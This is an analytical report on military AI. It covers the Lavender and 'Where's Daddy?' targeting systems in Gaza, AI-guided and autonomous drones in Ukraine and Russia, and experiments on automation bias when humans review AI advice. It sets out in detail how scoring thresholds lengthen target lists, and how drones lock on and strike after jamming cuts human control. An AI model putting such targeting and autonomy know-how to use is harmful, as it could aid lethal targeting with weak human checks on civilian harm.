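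"Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of people the army has already marked and alerts an officer when one of them seems to have come home. The officer can then propose bombing the house. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. The software does not assess whether someone is a fighter, and it cannot identify who is carrying the phone. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the IDF uses a tool with this function and warned that phone data cannot reliably place a specific person in a specific building.

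### How a score becomes a list

In a 2023 lecture, the head of data science at Unit 8200 described a tool for "finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology, and identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. Developers start by labelling people the army already considers members of armed groups. Everyone else is left unlabelled, including many civilians and some undiscovered members. The program finds features that are more common among the labelled people, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant or often changing phones or addresses. It then scores the unlabelled people by how closely they resemble the labelled ones.

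To turn resemblance into a probability, developers need to know what share of all members they have already found. Suppose the army knows one member in five, and that 12% of the people with a certain pattern of calls and contacts are known members. If the known members are typical of the rest, the share of people with that pattern who are really members is

0.12 / 0.2 = 0.6

or 60%. But if the army happens to know two in five of the members with this pattern, the same 12% implies only 30%. The data cannot settle which figure is right, so someone has to investigate a sample by hand. The assumption was doubtful in Gaza, because a senior officer told +972 that Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war. The examples were therefore probably weighted towards senior ones.

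A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said that their training examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry. A program trained this way can treat a rescue worker's pattern of phone calls as a sign of membership in Hamas. According to the officers, Lavender wrongly marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

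The score alone marks nobody. Someone has to choose a threshold, and that choice sets the length of the list. In an invented territory of 1,000,000 adults, 30,000 belong to an armed group. A test that catches 90% of the members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else marks

27,000 + 9,700 = 36,700 people

of whom 9,700, or 26%, are not members, because members are so rare. The other two rows below show what might happen if a commander moved the threshold. All the figures are invented.

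| Threshold | Members marked | Non-members marked | Length of list | Non-members on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 21,000 (70%) | 1,940 (0.2%) | 22,940 | 8% |
| Middle | 27,000 (90%) | 9,700 (1%) | 36,700 | 26% |
| Low | 28,500 (95%) | 29,100 (3%) | 57,600 | 51% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 20,900 names, of which only 1,500 belong to members. The last names added to a list are much less reliable than the list as a whole. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold, and that at times the system "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers".

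### What the officers described

At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people. According to +972's sources, intelligence staff manually reviewed several hundred of the markings about two weeks into the war and found that 90% of those people were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining why the software had marked each person.

An error rate of 10% would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly marked. The 10% comes from a sample, unlike the 26% in the invented example, which follows from assumed rates. It is a rough estimate, because if the staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the true rate could easily lie between 7% and 13%, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people. A more serious problem is that the check applied to the threshold in use at the time, and the army kept changing the threshold. People could also be affiliated with Hamas, which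 governed Gaza, without belonging to its armed wing.

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, long enough to hear whether the voice on the phone was a man's. Since the armed groups have no women in their military wings, a woman's voice meant that the software had probably made a mistake. In the invented example, if half of the 9,700 non-members were women, this check would remove 4,850 people and cut the share of non-members from 26% to 15%. It would not detect men whom the software had wrongly identified as members. B. said the most common mistake occurred when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man.

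The officers also said that the army was willing to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior member in the first weeks, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. In earlier wars the army had allowed no civilian deaths when it attacked low-ranking members. An American general who had helped run the air war against Islamic State said that he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. Three of the Israeli sources said that, to save expensive bombs, the army used only unguided ones on junior members, and these usually brought down the whole house.

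### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF answered these claims in a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, denying that it used any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful.

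In the statement, the IDF also said that commanders assess each strike individually rather than approving strikes by category. They weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians, it said, and do not carry out a strike if that harm would be excessive. It also said that most of its munitions were precision-guided, and that aircraft computers calculate an exact release point for the others. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and accused Hamas of placing fighters and weapons in homes, hospitals, schools and mosques. In the version in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF begins by calling some of the claims baseless and others a misunderstanding of its directives and of the law.

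The description of Lavender as a database has some support. The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) cites 16 soldiers and officials who said that Israel kept databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, and that one of them was Lavender. But three people told The Washington Post that Lavender's database also contained scores, and Unit 8200's head of data science had described in a lecture how people were ranked and a threshold chosen. That lecture is hard to reconcile with a denial that any system predicts whether a person is a terrorist.

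Much of the rest of the statement sets out what the directives require, while the officers described what their units did, so both accounts may be accurate. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary, notes that the IDF does not seem to deny using technology to produce targets at scale. The IDF also told The Washington Post that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes from the available evidence that the tools served speed more than accuracy, but adds that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

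### How carefully people checked

According to The Washington Post, vetting a target could take from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction by Lavender. When the war began, the army reduced this to one. In some cases poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming the prediction, and at times the only requirement was that the target was male.

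Kingsley also found that practice varied. Some officers would confirm a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing, but three officers said other units accepted anyone listed in Lavender. The IDF denied that this was its policy and said superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote to their West Point study that the early account of review within seconds was "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. They cite The Washington Post's investigation, which contradicts the idea that every review took seconds but also supports B.'s account that reviewers checked only whether the target was a man, at least for some units at some times. Nobody has published how often each kind of review took place. The claim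 about commanders is better supported, since officers on all sides of the dispute agree that people set the threshold.

The army probably had enough staff to spend longer checking each person. The Washington Post puts the target centre's staff early in the war at about 300 soldiers, working around the clock. If each worked eight hours a day, they had 2,400 working hours a day. Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, it would take 37,000 hours, or a little over 15 days. The soldiers also had other work, so it would have taken longer than that, but the estimate suggests that the army kept reviews short mainly because of the pace of bombing it had chosen.

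Another weak check was the estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill, which involved little AI. The IDF divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with its pre-war level to estimate how many residents remained. Officers then assumed that every building in a sector had emptied at the same rate. Suppose 60 people lived in a building before the war and phone use in its sector has dropped to a quarter of normal. The estimate would be 15 people, which is under a limit of 20. But if power cuts have shut off half of the remaining residents' phones, the real number is 30, and if displaced relatives have moved in, it is higher.

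Human Rights Watch found what appears to be data for such a model in the source code of an IDF website. The data covered the same 620 blocks, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. According to Kingsley, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned the IDF from November 2023 that the model's estimates were badly wrong. The estimates were also often hours old by the time of the strike. In one attack on a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad, no one had checked his location for seven hours. He had already left, and the bomb killed two women.

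### American suppliers

The IDF developed the Gospel and Lavender itself, but much of the material its analysts search passes through American software. An Associated Press investigation, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions about what could go* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), found that by March 2024 the military was using Microsoft's and OpenAI's AI almost 200 times as much as in the week before the October 7 attack. The data it stored on Microsoft's servers had doubled by July 2024. The military bought OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and OpenAI said it had no partnership with the military. Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021, and Palantir has a "strategic partnership" with Israel.

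These figures measure the military's overall use of the services, and only part of that use may have concerned targets. An intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that Azure transcribes and translates intercepted calls and messages. The officer said he searches the text for useful passages, such as one person giving another directions, and compares the results with the in-house targeting systems. A general-purpose model can therefore affect who ends up on a target list without scoring anyone.

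Its errors can do so too. OpenAI has acknowledged that its transcription model, Whisper, can make up sentences, including violent ones. The IDF says that someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations, but one officer had seen targeting mistakes caused by wrong machine translations into Hebrew. An internal audit had already found that some of the military's Arabic software missed important slang, according to The Washington Post. For example, Hamas members often said "watermelon" when they meant a bomb, and the software could not tell whether they meant the fruit or a bomb. Under Sariel, Unit 8200 had also cut its Arabic specialists in favour of engineers, which left fewer people able to catch such mistakes.

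Suppliers have limited influence if a rival can replace them. A Google employee warned that the Israeli military would turn to Amazon if Google did not quickly give it more access, according to a Washington Post report from January 2025 summarised by Common Dreams. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

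### Software and orders

At 1 p.m. on 7 October, the Israeli military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. According to +972's sources, officers received approval to adopt Lavender's lists automatically about two weeks later. By the fourteenth day of bombing, the dead already included 1,903 children, about 1,000 women and 187 elderly men.

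The sources disagree about the timing. One officer said the mass bombing of junior members took place only in the first week or two, which would mean it was nearly over when the approval came. Another said the army added tens of thousands of people to the tracking systems a few weeks later. +972 gives no count of the strikes that relied on Lavender, and Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army had used any of the tools. The claim that thousands of people died because of Lavender's decisions rests on the officers' testimony.

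On 7 October 2023, the new orders made warnings optional. Their effect can be seen in two strikes aimed at Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander whom Israel had known about for years and did not need an algorithm to identify. Before bombing his home in 2014, the air force telephoned two neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023, it bombed his siblings' home without warning while he was visiting, killing him and 20 members of his family, the youngest of whom was two months old.

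Better software would not have prevented most of the deaths in such attacks. An intelligence officer gave the example of one Hamas member at home with ten civilians. If the army bombed 100 such homes and 10% of the targets were wrongly marked, it would kill 900 civilians alongside the 90 real members, and another 110 in the other ten homes, including the ten men mistaken for members. A perfect version of Lavender would prevent those 110 deaths, or 11% of the 1,010 civilian deaths. The other 89% would result from the decisions to attack junior members at home and to accept the deaths of their families.

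The software mattered more for the number of attacks. The IDF struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, about 430 a day, compared with about 140 a day in 2021 and 100 to 120 in 2014. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force used up much of its pre-war target bank within days. Without a quick way to find more targets, it would presumably have had to slow down, as it had in earlier wars. Even so, the pace was highest in the first five days, at about 540 targets a day, when the air force could still draw on the pre-war bank. The IDF classed half of those targets as power targets, which reflects a choice about what kind of building to destroy. Software had also produced some of the pre-war bank, because the army had been generating targets with AI since at least 2021.

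The effects of the software and the orders multiply, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the blame. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts working by hand can find 100 fighters' homes and that strict orders limit civilian deaths to one per strike. Striking every home once would then kill 100 civilians. Software that found 1,000 homes would raise the total to 1,000, while looser orders that led to five deaths per strike would raise it to 500 without the software. Together they would cause 5,000 deaths. Of the 4,900 additional deaths, the software alone would account for 900 and the orders alone for 400, and the other 3,600 would occur only with both.

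Software may also have changed what officers were willing to do. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before, which is a reasonable argument for automation in an army whose own officers described a mood of revenge. But he added that the machine "did it coldly" and that this "made it easier". He also said superiors shouted for more targets. Analysts working by hand might have had to answer that there were none, but with Lavender they could lower the threshold to produce more.

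Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, whom the IDF had briefed on its AI, argued that finding the enemy faster would make a war shorter and less deadly. The war in Gaza lasted far longer than Israel's earlier wars there and killed many times more people. Because it also had much wider aims, the comparison does not refute Misztal's argument, but the war provides no evidence for it.

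### Casualties and inquiries

In May 2025, an internal Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad as dead or probably dead. By then, Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* uses these figures to estimate the civilian share. The estimate is uncertain because the database leaves out fighters whom the army could not name and the ministry's count probably misses many bodies. If 20,000 militants had died, as Israel's chief of staff said in January 2025, civilians would make up 62% of the dead. The IDF at first did not dispute the data, then said three weeks later that the figures were incorrect.

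The share of civilians among the dead did not fall after the mass targeting of junior members ended, which +972's sources said had happened by April 2024. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) uses data from the conflict monitor Acled for the months after Israel renewed its offensive in March 2025. These figures include all deaths, including shootings by ground troops, so they don't measure the effect of AI. They suggest that civilians made up a very large share of the dead with or without long lists of junior members.

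The database contains 47,653 names, more than the 37,000 people whom Lavender marked at its peak. The army believed it had killed fewer than one in five of the people in the database. Most of the people on Lavender's list therefore probably survived. The figure of 3,700 is an estimate of how many people Lavender wrongly marked, not how many died by mistake.

A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel was responsible for genocide in Gaza (quoted in Crawford 2025, *Human Toll in Gaza*). South Africa has brought the same charge at the International Court of Justice, in a case that has raised the question of whether software made crucial decisions about bombing. Israel says that it complies with international law. As of March 2026, it had never officially accepted that it had killed civilians in AI-assisted strikes, according to Airwars. Its own records may not settle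 whether it did. Eleven officers involved in choosing targets told Kingsley that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike. According to The Washington Post, reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a recommendation came from an analyst or an algorithm.

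## Drones that steer themselves to the target in Ukraine, 2023–2026

With many Ukrainian drones, a pilot chooses the target and software flies the last stretch. This terminal guidance spread because pilots kept losing contact with their drones moments before impact. The division of work is the reverse of that in Gaza, where software proposed targets and people carried out the attacks.

Most of these aircraft are small, cheap first-person-view (FPV) drones loaded with explosives. The pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has claimed that drones now account for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

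The 2025 CSIS study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, explains why the radio link between pilot and drone fails. Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers, which drown out radio signals within 200 to 300 metres. Ukraine's own jammers often interfere too, and hills or buildings can block the signal. Even when the link works, it may lag by two to three seconds. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 22 metres in two seconds, so the pilot may be aiming at a place it has already left.

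### What TFL-1 does

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, founded by Yaroslav Azhnyuk, makes a guidance module called TFL-1. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in a field outside Kyiv. The pilot flew the drone by hand and selected a target, a car that an employee was driving. When a red flash on the monitor showed that the software had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car by itself.

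The software takes over about 500 metres from the target, usually while the drone is still outside a portable jammer's range. One program tracks the target in the camera image while another steers the drone towards it, correcting for wind and the target's movement, and neither needs a radio link.

A human is therefore in the loop until the drone locks onto its target. After that, with VGI-9, another Ukrainian system, the pilot can still make small corrections if the signal holds. If jamming has cut the signal, no human is even on the loop, because nobody can see what the drone is about to hit or call off the attack.

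### Four abilities under one name

Ukraine has no legal definition of "autonomous drone", and CSIS found that its military uses the term for unmanned systems in general. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* treats last-mile guidance as part of navigation, although chasing a truck and crossing a country without satellite signals are quite different problems. For clarity, this section separates four abilities.

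| Ability | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Following a target that a person chose | Wide use | Wide use |
| Navigating without satellite signals | In use, especially on long-range drones | Present in recovered drones |
| Recognising types of target | In use, mainly to help pilots | Present in recovered drones |
| Choosing a target unaided | Trials, and one unconfirmed report of deaths | Trials in attacks on a city |

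The evidence is best for drones locking onto a target that an operator has already picked. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until now machine vision has been used on a large scale only for this.

Long-range drones need another way to navigate because jamming makes satellite navigation unreliable. Some compare the view from their camera with stored images of the ground. The Lyutyi, which reportedly carried out up to 80% of Ukraine's successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, could fly parts of its route by itself in 2025, but an operator flew most of the final approach by hand. A TFL-1 drone works in almost the opposite way, with a person flying it until the final approach, but news reports could call both "AI drones".

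In 2025 CSIS described onboard AI as limited to recognizing and tracking objects at a basic level. Later claims go further. Ukraine's Khartia brigade uses Bumblebee drones from a company owned by former Google head Eric Schmidt. LB.ua's *Development Can No Longer Be Stopped* (2026) reports that their software can pick out a specific target, lock on and complete the attack with or without a pilot. This could mean that the drone chooses targets unaided, or only that it can continue toward a target the pilot chose before jamming cut the connection.

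Fedorov says Ukraine is also using Russian-occupied Crimea to test software that selects targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August 2026 article from the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, cites an older claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer. He told New Scientist that ten drones with no link to an operator had attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years earlier. People who inspected the area with other drones found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. UNITED24 Media calls his statements the only evidence that such drones have killed soldiers, but one engineer's account is not enough to confirm it.

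The same article says Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets. Either the Crimean tests are exempt from that rule or the ministry applies it less strictly than its wording suggests.

### The Zaporizhzhia petrol station

Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2025 that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, could find and choose targets by itself. Examining captured drones can show what their software can do, but rarely whether the software chose the target in a particular attack. Ukraine has published more about the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone.

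On 6 July 2026 about six Russian Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. One exploded nearby and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent the drone to the station, and its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, was meant to select the exact target. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching the station. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians.

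Ukrainian investigators give several reasons for thinking no pilot was involved. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group was transmitting. They carried small civilian computers. The one in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted and held images of the terrain and code showing what kinds of object the software would attack. These findings make remote control very unlikely, but they all come from the Ukrainian side, and the wreckage that reporters photographed came from two other drones.

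The software also had a limited choice, because a person selected the petrol station and the program only had to find a propane tank there. The drone steered badly, and as far as anyone knows, a wrong choice of target did not cause these deaths. If it had steered well, it would have hit propane tanks at the station, which might have killed more people. As in the Barisha strike of 2019, better software would not have corrected the human decision that put civilians in danger.

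It is unclear how common such attacks are. Three days before the strike, Kostenko (2026) reported in *Russia Is Using Autonomous Molniya Drones with Artificial Intelligence En Masse in Zaporizhzhia* that a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash" claimed mass use had begun. Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing the drones since May. Both accounts could be accurate, because Russia launched the drones in waves and may be testing them in large numbers.

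### How often guided drones hit

Frontline operators told CSIS that FPV missions usually succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. The CSIS study puts the rate with autonomous guidance at 70 to 80%. Other figures come from a manufacturer, The Fourth Law, whose chief executive has claimed two to four times as many hits for about 10% more cost, according to DroneXL (2026). Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results with FPV drone final approach autonomy* gives the company's claim as two to five times. RBC-Ukraine, relaying the French newspaper Le Monde, reports that the first ten launches all hit.

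| Reported by | Without guidance | With guidance | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for the best pilots | 70–80% | Interviews with soldiers, officials and companies, some of which sell guidance |
| DroneXL | Not given | 2 to 4 times as many hits | The Fourth Law, which sells TFL-1 |
| Defence Connect | Not given | 2 to 5 times as many successful missions | The Fourth Law |
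| RBC-Ukraine | Not given | 10 hits in 10 launches | Early test data |

None of these is an independent trial. When the module went on sale, Defence Matters noted that nobody had published independent test data, and DroneXL still described the figures as manufacturer's claims in July 2026. Ten hits in ten launches is not decisive, because a system with a true hit rate of 75% would achieve it in about one in 18 such tests. Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, whose brigade has flown TFL-1 since March 2025, calls it effective against jamming but gives no hit rate.

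The hit rate also depends on whether it is counted per launch or per lock. If a unit launches 100 drones, 60 get close enough for the pilot to lock on, and 45 hit, the hit rate is 75% per lock but 45% per launch. TFL-1 cannot help the other 40, which crashed, were shot down or found no target before the last 500 metres. For a unit to go from 15% to 75% of launches, nearly all of its earlier failures would have had to happen in the final seconds. That is possible where jammers are dense, but not everywhere.

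The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. By CSIS's figures, guidance makes an ordinary pilot about five to eight times as successful, but a highly skilled one only 1.4 to 2.7 times as successful. The technology therefore replaces skill more than it adds to it. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use such drones in half an hour to a day, which may matter as much to a short-handed army as the accuracy.

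The average number of drones needed for one hit is 1 divided by the hit rate. At a low rate of 15% and a high rate of 75%, that gives

1 / 0.15 ≈ 6.7 drones

1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.3 drones

This roughly agrees with CSIS, which says that crews can need one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently, a commander would need 15 unguided drones but only two guided ones for a 90% chance of at least one hit. In September 2025 one manufacturer's drone with TFL-1 cost about $448. Based on the company's figure that the module adds 10% to the price, the drone would have cost about $407 without it. A hit would cost about $2,700 without guidance and $600 with it. For an expert who already hits 40% of the time, guidance would reduce the cost per hit from about $1,000 to $600.

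### How many drones have it

In 2024 Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones and began buying 10,000 with AI, about one for every 200 built. The defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. By July 2026, according to DroneXL, Ukrainian factories were fitting The Fourth Law's modules to tens of thousands of drones a month. Production of long-range drones, which mostly use AI for navigation, averaged 300 a day in August 2026, and Ukraine planned to raise that to 1,000 a day (Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026)).

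If "tens of thousands" means 30,000 a month, the company's modules go into 360,000 drones a year, or 8% of the 2025 purchasing plan. As a rough check, if 75% of those 30,000 drones hit something, they would account for 22,500, or 11%, of the roughly 200,000 drone strikes that troops logged in Delta in June 2026. Including other companies' systems would raise both shares. DroneXL wrote that last-mile targeting was already standard practice across the FPV fleet in October 2025, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers unless "standard" means that most units had some. ForUA's *AI Has Begun to Control Drones on the Battlefield* reported that in August 2026 the ministry still described machine vision on every frontline drone as a goal, and that the state's marketplace for military units had 46 AI products.

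Some drones avoid jamming without AI guidance by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which carries the picture and the pilot's commands without a radio signal. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that these drones make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but the pilot stays in control until impact. The National Guard's drone units doubled their frequency of hits in 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Three Minutes per Target* (2026). Because the Guard was also switching to cable, the increase is not by itself evidence that AI guidance works.

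### What can go wrong after the lock

Both armies set out inflatable tanks and dummy guns as decoys. CSIS claims that AI can identify decoys that fool the human eye, but it also lists decoys among the most pressing problems for recognition software. The advantage probably shifts back and forth, because developers retrain the software on new footage and the enemy then changes the decoys. With TFL-1, the pilot still chooses the target, so if the pilot mistakes a dummy for a tank, the system makes the drone more likely to hit the dummy.

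The same is true of every other mistake in choosing a target. Suppose one in ten of the objects pilots select is wrong, perhaps a decoy or a farmer's truck. At a hit rate of 15%, 100 drones would hit an average of 13.5 right targets and 1.5 wrong ones. At 75%, they would hit 67.5 right targets and 7.5 wrong ones. The proportion of wrong hits stays at one in ten, but there would be five times as many if the army launched the same number of drones. The number need not rise if the army used its better aim to launch fewer.

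The software can also lose its target behind smoke, trees or a building, and fog, rain, snow and darkness make recognition harder. If a similar vehicle passes close by, the software may lock onto it instead. Recognition only partly prevents this. ZIR, a Ukrainian system that CSIS describes, detects not only tanks but also civilian cars and minivans, presumably because soldiers drive those too.

A soldier can gain legal protection from attack after a drone has locked on to him. An army may not attack soldiers who are surrendering, or who are too badly wounded to fight and have stopped fighting. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres, which is long enough for a man to drop his rifle and raise his hands, but software that follows a chosen target will keep following him. A pilot might notice and try to steer the drone away, but only if the link still works.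 This is a growing problem where drones do most of the fighting, and a surrender there may be seen only through a camera. A Russian prisoner quoted by CSIS had seen only drones, and not a single Ukrainian soldier, until he surrendered.

How much worse self-steering drones make the war depends on which weapon they replace. An artillery shell may fly for more than a minute, nobody can recall it, and the gun crew may never see the target. A drone whose pilot watches until the last 500 metres gives a person more control than a shell does, but less than a drone on a cable, whose pilot can turn it aside at the last moment.

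### The argument from survival

Ukraine's main argument is that it has fewer soldiers than Russia and must limit its losses. The officials whom CSIS interviewed want machines to replace people in direct combat, and the study calls this an existential necessity. Azhnyuk adds that people decide how to use any tool. He told NPR that his drones are "no more likely for a Terminator uprising than a warehouse with artillery shells". The comparison is fair as far as misalignment goes, since a program that follows a truck has no aims of its own. But it doesn't address accidents and misuse, because shells also kill the wrong people when someone aims them badly.

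The International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons that work without human involvement, while some experts argue that such weapons are safer, according to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026). Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told UNITED24 Media that the rules need to be clearer, and states are still negotiating them at the UN. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) fears that battlefield incentives will push aside human judgements about proportionate force and non-combatants. Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine, but he accepts that a country whose existence is at stake will use whatever it has.

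Hoskins's objection applies better to target lists than to TFL-1, whose pilot finds the target without waiting for a recommendation. The argument from survival is strong for this kind of guidance, because jamming would otherwise waste many of the drones and a person still makes the choice that matters most to civilians.

The argument from necessity is weaker for software that chooses targets unaided. Such software has two main military advantages: it can attack where no pilot has a link, and it lets one person launch more drones than anyone could fly. In both cases nobody checks who is being attacked. Ukraine seems to accept that necessity has limits. DroneXL found in October 2025 that the country had deliberately left target selection for long-range drones to people, because these drones spend hours over civilian areas. An army can also defeat some jamming by connecting drones to their pilots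 by cable, which keeps the pilots in control.

Those limits may not last if each side uses the other's progress to justify loosening them. Russia has tested targeting without human help on a Ukrainian city, and Ukraine is testing its own in Crimea. The Fourth Law's published plan for its modules starts with terminal guidance and moves on to automatic detection and attack. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

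## Experiments on human review of AI advice, 2022–2026

Armed forces that use AI for targeting usually promise that a person will approve each attack. This review protects civilians only if that person notices when the software is wrong. Researchers have measured both automation bias (accepting wrong advice) and algorithm aversion (rejecting right advice), mostly with volunteers at computer screens.

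### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy, judging by the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then saw an identification from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and people could keep or change their first answer.

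People who knew the least about AI changed their answers 20% of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate peaked at 25% among people with some knowledge and experience of AI, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The differences are modest, and the last figure rests on only 25 of the 9,000 participants, those who answered both knowledge questions correctly. Changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. Participants had good reason to listen to an adviser, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing. The results are more telling for people who had done badly in practice. About half of the changes made after AI advice by those with the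 least AI background were improvements, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

Whether the advice came from a human or an AI mattered less than how it was described. People followed a well-tested human analyst slightly more often than a well-tested AI, so some apparent deference to machines may be deference to advice in general.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers about half as often, in 6.5% of rounds against 11.6%. (The paper's summary statistics give 14% and 23%, a difference it leaves unexplained, but the ratio is similar.)

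Cadets followed an adviser described as well tested nearly twice as often as one described as still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while civilians hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. However, the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random regardless of the description, so the cadets were responding to a label that carried no information. Relying on such labels makes sense only if they are accurate, and in a headquarters they may come from the company that sold the software.

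To measure automation bias, the researchers counted only the rounds with AI advice among the five easier ones, where people could check the answer by eye. Civilians switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of these trials and cadets in 3.9%. Both percentages appear to be based on all of these trials, including those in which the advice was right. Four of the nine versions of the message involved an AI, so 702 civilians would have had about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice, close to the 1,592 counted in the paper. In a separate analysis of only the trials with wrong advice, adjusted for differences such as age and sex, the rates were 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets.

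The algorithm aversion figures, 45.1% for civilians and 44.4% for cadets, probably have a related flaw. If half of the advice was right, these figures mean that people rejected about 90% of the correct advice. That is plausible only if the count includes people who kept an answer that already agreed with the AI. The paper's conclusion that aversion was far more common than bias is therefore doubtful.

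Even the corrected figures do not show how many errors a reviewer would catch, because they leave out people who made the same mistake as the machine before seeing its advice. In practice, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and civilians 52%. If they did equally well in the timed rounds, and nobody who agreed with the machine had second thoughts, 100 wrong proposals would have had roughly these results:

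| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer had already made the same mistake | 23 | 48 |
| Reviewer gave up a right answer | 8 | 18 |
| Reviewer stopped the error | 69 | 34 |

On this estimate, cadets would have let through about three in ten of the machine's errors. They would have stopped 35 more errors than civilians, 25 because they were better at recognising aircraft and ten because they were more resistant to bad advice.

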